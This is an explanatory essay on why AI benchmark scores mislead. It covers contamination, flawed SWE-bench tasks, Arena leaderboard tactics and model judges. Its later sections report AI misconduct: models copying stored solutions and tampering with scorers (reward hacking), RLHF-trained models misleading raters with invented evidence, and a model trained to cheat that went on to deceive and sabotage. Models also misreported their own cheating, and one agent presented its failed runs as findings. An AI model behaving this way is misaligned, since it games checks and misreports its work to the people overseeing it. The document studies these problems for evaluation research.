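Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and outsiders can't measure it without the training data. Outsiders can instead try to get a model to recite a test question, or write new questions and see whether its score falls. When researchers wrote new questions for GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues think probably indicates contamination.

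Practice is harder to detect because it leaves no copied text to find. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with the formula

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

where *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it, *c* is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers had begun to report more practice of this kind, and 0 for earlier ones. The number of interest is *θ*, the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

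The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on exam-style questions or math problems and retested them. The advantage shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance. They could also create such an advantage by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

Another experiment helps rule out memorized answers. On two other benchmarks, which scored models by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, newer models had no advantage. They had a large advantage when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem instead to have become better at multiple choice.

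This is good evidence that practice explained most of the newer models' lead, at least among these 56. The practice may still have been useful, because a model that has practiced word problems may really be better at them, and a customer who needs them solved has no reason to care how it learned. But the experiment shows that the older models could have caught up with little practice, so the lead was poor evidence of a deeper advance.

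### When the scores run out

*BYOB*, an essay on AI testing, traces several benchmarks from release to replacement. GLUE, a language benchmark, came out in 2018. Models outscored non-expert people on it within a year, and SuperGLUE followed in 2019. Scores on MMLU leveled off after GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, though models were still improving rapidly on other tests. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, has ten answer choices per question instead of MMLU's four, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 10%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

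Saturation makes even a large improvement hard to measure. The evaluation group METR rates models by how long the hardest tasks they can solve would take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

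Developers have a strong incentive at this stage to move to a harder test, which gives them room to show progress, but it is less clear what that test should contain. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive but that the field has a much clearer method for it than for creating meaningful benchmarks. New tests therefore often use harder tasks of the same kind, and they can have the old test's faults as well as its reputation.

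### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known coding benchmarks went through this cycle twice in two years. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The project's tests, which the model cannot see, check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

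People wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and some of the tests reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which someone reported that a program ignored one of its settings. To pass, a fix had to display, word for word, a warning that the programmers had agreed on only in a later discussion.

OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three people judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI also used the benchmark to help judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. It warned from the start that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training.

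By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function with a specific name. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

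That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, so the leading models could barely improve without passing faulty tasks. Some models also passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered nearly impossible from the description alone. For one of these, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the missing detail from the project's release notes.

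OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, using up to 15 turns per task to draw out what they had memorized about it. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given a fragment of the bug report, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and solution when given only the task's ID number.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development, and stopped reporting them. The examples prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this had added, so its conclusion goes further than its evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they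 are.

### SWE-Bench Pro inherits the problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had built it from 41 projects, with 1,865 harder tasks, some of which could take a professional days. They published 731 tasks and withheld the rest, including some from start-ups' private code. For the public tasks, they chose projects whose licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the tasks, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)*.

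At first, the new benchmark seemed to leave plenty of room for models to improve. GPT-5 had the best score, 23.3%, when leading models were scoring above 70% on Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public tracker to the new test. OpenAI's search for leaks had found some, but they were rarer and milder than before.

The best score rose to 80.3% within eight months. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the solution from a project's stored history. This is reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the task as intended. Replacing SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, changed the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's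 Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

OpenAI audited the public tasks and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the public set), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34%). In one case, the instructions specified a single space in the output, but the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

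| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Early score | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
| Best score when OpenAI withdrew its support | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Tasks judged faulty in the audit | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

The best model's score of 80.3% means that it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. For 69 of the broken tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were lax enough to let incomplete fixes through. Passing the other broken tasks would have taken luck, a shrewd guess at an unstated requirement or knowledge of the original solution. The score was therefore misleading, because the tests rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incorrect ones.

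DeepSWE, the replacement, soon had problems too. In one week around the start of September, four companies announced models with DeepSWE scores between 67.4% and 75.4%. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) shows that the companies tested their models under different conditions rather than in one controlled comparison. Those conditions include the harness, the software that gives a coding model instructions and tools and limits how long it may run. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Opus 5 model, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model.

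OpenAI could disown both coding benchmarks because its engineers had their own idea of a correct fix, independent of the tests. They knew the work best and had not fully equated the score with the ability. A customer who saw only the headline number had no separate standard to check it against.

### Hardt's defense of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist whose group ran the equal-training experiment, accepts most of the case against benchmarks but still thinks they drove progress. He makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test data away. Instead, they put it online and competed on it for years, which Hardt calls "the mistake that made machine learning". Yet ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade.

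He explains this by separating scores from rankings. Suppose three programs classify 90%, 85% and 80% of a benchmark's photographs correctly, but only 78%, 72% and 66% of a fresh set. All three scores fell, but the ranking stayed the same, so the benchmark still identified the best program. Researchers have repeatedly found this pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a data set called ImageNot from messy web images, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

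A flawed measure can still be useful if its rankings are stable, because an engineer choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better. Stable rankings are less help to someone who wants to know whether a model can reason, or fix bugs without supervision, because that depends on its level of ability. Hardt's defense therefore supports using benchmarks to select methods much more than it supports naming scores after abilities. His argument that progress shows benchmarks worked is also, as he says, an observation in hindsight, and nobody can test whether the 2010s would have brought the same progress without ImageNet.

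In the ImageNot experiment, every design also learned from the same data. In Chollet's terms, the researchers were comparing learners, not just the skills that training had given them. Language models have had very different training, so their ranking may reflect which model was trained most on the kind of task being tested. Hardt compares this to choosing between a strong student who has barely studied for the exam and a weaker one who has crammed.

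### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the earlier method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they gave every model the same practice on that benchmark's training questions. They used Kendall's *τ* to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

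Without practice, the average *τ* was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With practice it was 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two math benchmarks, *τ* rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After practice, a single factor, similar to Spearman's *g*, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

This factor may largely reflect size and computing power. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks can easily produce similar rankings when models differ that much in size. Their rankings of the leading commercial models, which are much closer together, would probably agree less. The method also can't show a customer which model is best to use as it is, and Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for that.

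Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a math benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which practice data they used to prepare the model. Their own preparation method needs only one question with a known answer. After training on that question, the model answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and the researchers reward it for matching its own most common answer to each.

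They used this to compare a small math model with versions that other teams had trained further to improve its reasoning. These versions had outscored the original by an average of 27 points, but after the same preparation the gap almost vanished. Only a version trained on the output of a much stronger model kept a clear lead. Most of the advertised gains were therefore easy to reproduce, though the preparation is itself a form of training and may have improved the original model's math as well as its familiarity with the test.

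Other research suggests that rankings can be fragile. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) concerns models that turn text into numbers so that computers can compare meanings. When researchers altered the test passages, for example by lengthening or translating them, the new rankings on English data had an average *τ* of only 0.56 with the originals, which means that about 22% of pairs of models changed places. Rankings from repeated runs of the same alteration agreed more closely than this, so chance was not the main cause.

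Combining many tests into one ranking adds another weakness. Suppose model A comes first and model B second on two tests, and they swap places on a third. A has the better average rank. Now add two weaker models that trail both on the first two tests but come between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that test, and B takes the overall lead, although neither model has changed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay warns that popular collections of language-model tests have this problem, so the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to them.

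### Hidden, dated and audited tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination. *BYOB* describes one example, First Proof, a set of ten research problems that eleven mathematicians drew from their own unpublished work. But such a set is no longer secret once its answers are public, and writing another takes expertise that few people have.

Outsiders have difficulty checking a secret test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had composed or vetted the tasks. Hidden tasks can be as faulty as public ones, and fewer people can notice the faults. A score from an independent organization that holds the questions and publishes its methods would be more convincing than a developer's score for its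 own model.

Secret questions can also lose their value through repeated use. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally able versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation). The highest score will typically be almost two points above the versions' true level. If the developer keeps that version and repeats the process, it will gradually fit the model to the test without seeing the questions. Limiting submissions reduces the problem.

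Dated tests use questions that did not exist when the developer collected the training data. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each programming problem was published. If a model does much better on problems published before its training cutoff than on later ones, contamination is a likely cause. The later problems might also be harder, so a careful tester would check whether models with later cutoffs show the same drop at the same date. Frequently replacing the questions leaves fewer in each batch, which widens the margin of error. It also makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

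Checking when test questions were published doesn't address a model's practice on similar tasks. Some researchers have tried to keep benchmarks difficult by repeatedly collecting new questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group formalized this approach and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

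Audits address broken tasks, which keeping tasks secret or relying on their dates does not fix. But audits can miss some. SWE-bench Verified was the product of an audit in which three developers checked each task, and a later audit still found broken ones. The later audit examined only tasks that a model had often failed, which is a good way to find overly strict tests but could miss lax ones that accept wrong answers. AI agents now make it affordable to inspect every task, though people should check their verdicts, particularly when a developer's model is judging a test on which that developer competes.

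Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include what reviewers found and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the organizers checked for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. AI companies already add footnotes to some coding scores to warn of possible memorization, but readers can't tell from a footnote how much to subtract from the score. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit. With those verdicts, anyone who had the models' results could recalculate the scores on the sound tasks and see whether the ranking changed.

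## What do AI systems learn when approval is the score?

Engineers can check a bug fix by running tests, even if some tests are faulty, but no test can settle whether a summary is fair or advice is sensible. For tasks like these, AI developers ask people which answers they prefer and train models to write more answers like those. A model can earn approval by being right or by seeming right to someone who has no time to check.

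### How preferences become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a number.
3. They train the original model to write answers that get high numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

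The reward model usually calculates the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)), where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the scores it gives the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%.

When raters compare answers, presentation can affect which one they choose. Suppose one answer is correct but hesitant, the other is wrong but confident, and only raters who spot the error choose the correct one. If 30% spot it, the confident answer wins 70% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 points higher. Further training then makes the original model more confident but no more accurate. The reward model is working as designed, because it was built to predict what raters choose.

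Reward models also make their own mistakes, giving high scores to answers that raters would dislike. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that developers can usually catch this by reading a few answers. Answers that fool raters are harder to catch, because they may fool the developers too.

### Approval rose but accuracy did not

Wen and colleagues tested for this with two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In one, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every test, an average of 34 per problem.

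The researchers had people judge the output of small models, with 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. Thirty-five raters experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question. Another ten, students who knew Python, had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of a model they were judging.

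For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

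| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

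The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With one of the reading rewards, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, and some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which wrong programs now often passed. In one example, the later program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not making less effort.

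When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose, and the models misled raters far less often than models trained on approval did. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The reading model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its arguments often left raters unsure. A developer who judged these models by approval alone could have concluded that the more accurate method was hardly worth using.

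The time limits probably made the effect larger. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), so nobody could check an argument properly in three minutes. But people who rate chatbots are often in a hurry too, and training with a reward model based on unhurried judgments still produced a model that misled hurried raters. The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practice it, because the reward was designed to imitate raters' habits rather than learned from their choices.

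The models were also small and are now old, and evidence on newer ones comes from different experiments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes research that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat, and also began to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. Training it for human approval with RLHF made it behave well in ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved when programming. Because the researchers set out to produce a cheating model, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same outcome.

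Newer models also give unreliable accounts of their own work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models that had attempted to cheat in its tests whether they had done anything prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, a rater who relied on a model's own report would have approved work that broke the rules.

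### Ranking models by public vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publicly ranks AI models by approval. Since 2023, visitors have typed in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with a formula like the one in a reward model. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53%.

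Developers can learn what visitors tend to ask and like, although they cannot train on a fixed list of questions because visitors can ask anything. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that 7.3% of the requests in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. They also trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena.

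| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on requests from Arena | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. LMArena, which runs Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this experiment involved no human votes, because another AI model picked the winners on a fixed set of 500 requests. That is a fair reason not to treat the figures as gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose that test because its rankings closely match Arena's, but the match might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. Users also want more than knowledge, and the extra training may have made the answers more useful in ways that MMLU doesn't measure.

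### The luckiest of 27 models

Singh and colleagues also found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names, then publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They began the study after finding that Arena showed Cohere's model to visitors less often than commercial rivals.

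As with repeated submissions to a secret benchmark, publishing only the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's level even if the versions are equally good. On Arena the errors come from who happened to vote and what they asked. If they are independent and normally distributed, the largest of *n* errors has an expected size, measured in standard deviations, of

- 0.56 for 2 versions
- 1.54 for 10 versions
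- 2.00 for 27 versions
- 2.25 for 50 versions.

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, the luckiest should score about two standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10, so the luckiest of 27 versions would score about 20 points too high. That gives only a slight advantage in any single vote, but it could move a model up several places, since four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

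LMArena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and differed by no more than the expected noise. That is true, and it is also why picking the higher score is misleading. Its reply to the paper's simulation was stronger. The simulation suggested that testing ten versions could add about 100 points, but that figure depended on how widely Singh and colleagues assumed the scores would vary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It added that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

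Both sides have a point, because real versions differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose the versions' true scores and the errors in measuring them each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 versions will then appear about 28 points above the average one. About 14 of those points are luck and will disappear when new people vote. The other 14 are real, but they measure only how much more Arena's visitors like that version.

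The version of Llama 4 on Arena differed from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. New votes would not have corrected that score, because visitors did prefer the customized model.

Arena also stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. This reply disappointed Willison because a company could still test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and hide the other results. Arena has since tightened its rules without forbidding this. Since September 2025, it has labeled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still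 lets developers test several versions in private. Under that policy, a company that wants a score published before the public release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is the one it will release. These rules deal with lucky scores and switched models, but developers can still train for whatever pleases voters.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer longer answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type. Arena tries to remove this advantage by estimating it from the votes. In a simplified version with length alone, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is

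(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ) + *γ*(*ℓ*ₐ − *ℓ*ᵦ)

where *s* is a model's strength, *ℓ* is the length of its answer, and *γ* is how much extra length helps across all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a lead of about 0.41 on this scale. If A's answers are longer by an amount that would normally add 0.41 by itself, the corrected strengths are equal. Headings, lists and bold type get similar terms.

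Arena's operators first published rankings corrected in this way in August 2024. Length mattered much more than formatting. GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena reports that in May 2026 it used the same method on two other biases in some of its votes. People favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

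The correction adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or useful detail, so it may remove credit a model deserves for including a necessary warning. The effect of style also depends on the task. Arena stopped applying the correction to its ranking of search models in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The method corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and counting words and headings would not have helped the raters who believed invented statistics.

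### Models that judge models

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a model to pick the better answer. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, from the team that created Chatbot Arena, found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but it may share human raters' weaknesses. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which model judges favored longer answers and were swayed by citations and formatting whether or not the answer was correct.

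Model judges may also favor their own writing. Zheng's team found that GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and that the gap was about 25 points for one of Anthropic's early models. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the team thought its data were too limited to establish a bias. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found stronger evidence by training models to recognize their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it favored its own summaries.

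A model judge may favour its own writing simply because that writing is predictable to it. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges rated text higher than people did when the text was predictable to the model, whoever had written it. The interviewers Lauren Rivera studied had a similar bias towards the familiar, preferring candidates who solved problems as they did.

A small preference can grow if the judge also chooses the training data. Suppose half of a model's answers are in the judge's favored style, and the two styles are equally good. The developer draws pairs of answers at random, and whenever the styles differ, the judge picks its favorite 60% of the time. The developer then trains the next model on the winners. If the favored style has a share *p* of the answers, its share in the next round is

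*p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

so it rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. This assumes that each new model copies the mixture of styles exactly and that the judge's bias stays the same. If the newest model becomes the next judge, the bias could get stronger, as it did at the consulting firm.

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues built a loop of this kind in 2024. A version of Llama 2 wrote answers, judged them and trained on its own judgments, and the improved model then repeated the process. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a popular test rose from about 10% to 20%, while its answers became more than twice as long. The answers may well have improved, but the test's judge was another language model that could also favor longer answers, so the higher win rate is weak evidence of how much they improved.

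Model judges are more trustworthy when they have a fact to check, because finding an error in a record depends less on taste than deciding which of two essays is better. Arena used to apply simple rules to decide whether a coding model's command had failed, but the rules counted some correct tests as failures and missed errors that the commands had hidden. In October 2026 Arena replaced the rules with a model that examines each command's purpose and result.

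### Cheating an automatic grader

If approval is unreliable, developers can reward results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Rewarding correctness worked much better for Wen and colleagues. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* attributes many of AI's recent gains in reasoning to this approach. The approach also creates opportunities for reward hacking, in which models settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this.

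A grader can reward poor work even when nobody is cheating. Arena once measured how well models respond to correction by checking whether they fixed a mistake as soon as a user pointed it out. A model could earn credit only after making a mistake, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. Arena changed the rule in September 2026.

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that compares how often models cheat. The rates below, from 25 test scenarios, appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

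| Model | Developer | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reward hacking is evidently avoidable when training powerful models, since some of the most capable ones rarely did it, but even low rates matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to 0%, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. A model with a 0.8% rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities like those in the test.

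How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but its rate was 11% on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. IT Brew reports that it was still the most honest model on CheatBench, where Grok's rate was 78%. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scored them. The rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and depended strongly on how developers trained the models after their initial training on text. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4% in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These tests used different temptations and definitions of cheating, so a rate from any one of them is a poor estimate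 of how often a model will cheat at work.

### When agents see a cheat accepted

All these tests examined models individually, but AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see which work the grader accepted. The agents received programming problems in which one test had the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

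When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record may have shown agents how to cheat, or "accepted" may have worked as permission. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. When the record showed the same cheat but added that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. So the label mattered, but most agents still cheated after the acceptance was reversed. Permission also had an effect when there was nothing to copy. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team members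 with an empty record cheated.

Catching cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came in time. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it was marked accepted.

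Cheating carried over to new problems under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Agents whose first record had also been empty cheated on 32%. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%, not much above that baseline. Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

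These rates come from problems that no agent could pass honestly, so they don't show how often teams cheat in ordinary work. Models also differed in how far one accepted cheat in the record swayed them. Among agents using GPT-4.1, it raised the share that cheated from 9% to 86%, while for GPT-5.6 Terra the share went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Difficulty can't easily explain why it didn't cheat, since it had identified exactly what was wrong.

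The consulting firm's standard took years to change because recruits first had to become interviewers, whereas Vaid's agents only had to read a file. No correct program could pass the faulty test, so the record showed honest work being rejected and cheating being accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. This would give agents better examples to follow, provided someone has checked the hidden tests too.

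## Do AI systems with high scores do as well on real work and new problems?

Even a test that no model can cheat covers only the tasks written for it. Companies buy AI systems for work that nobody has turned into a test, so the most direct outside check is to give a model some of that work and ask whether the people who need it would accept the result. Several organizations tried this in 2026.

### Work that Epoch would accept from its own staff

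Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many benchmarks into one index. In autumn 2026, it also gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch judged the results against the requirements it would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model that met all of them would score 100%, and Epoch could hand the task over to it.

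Six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. At that level, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision, and somebody would have had to find each mistake first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

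The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow.

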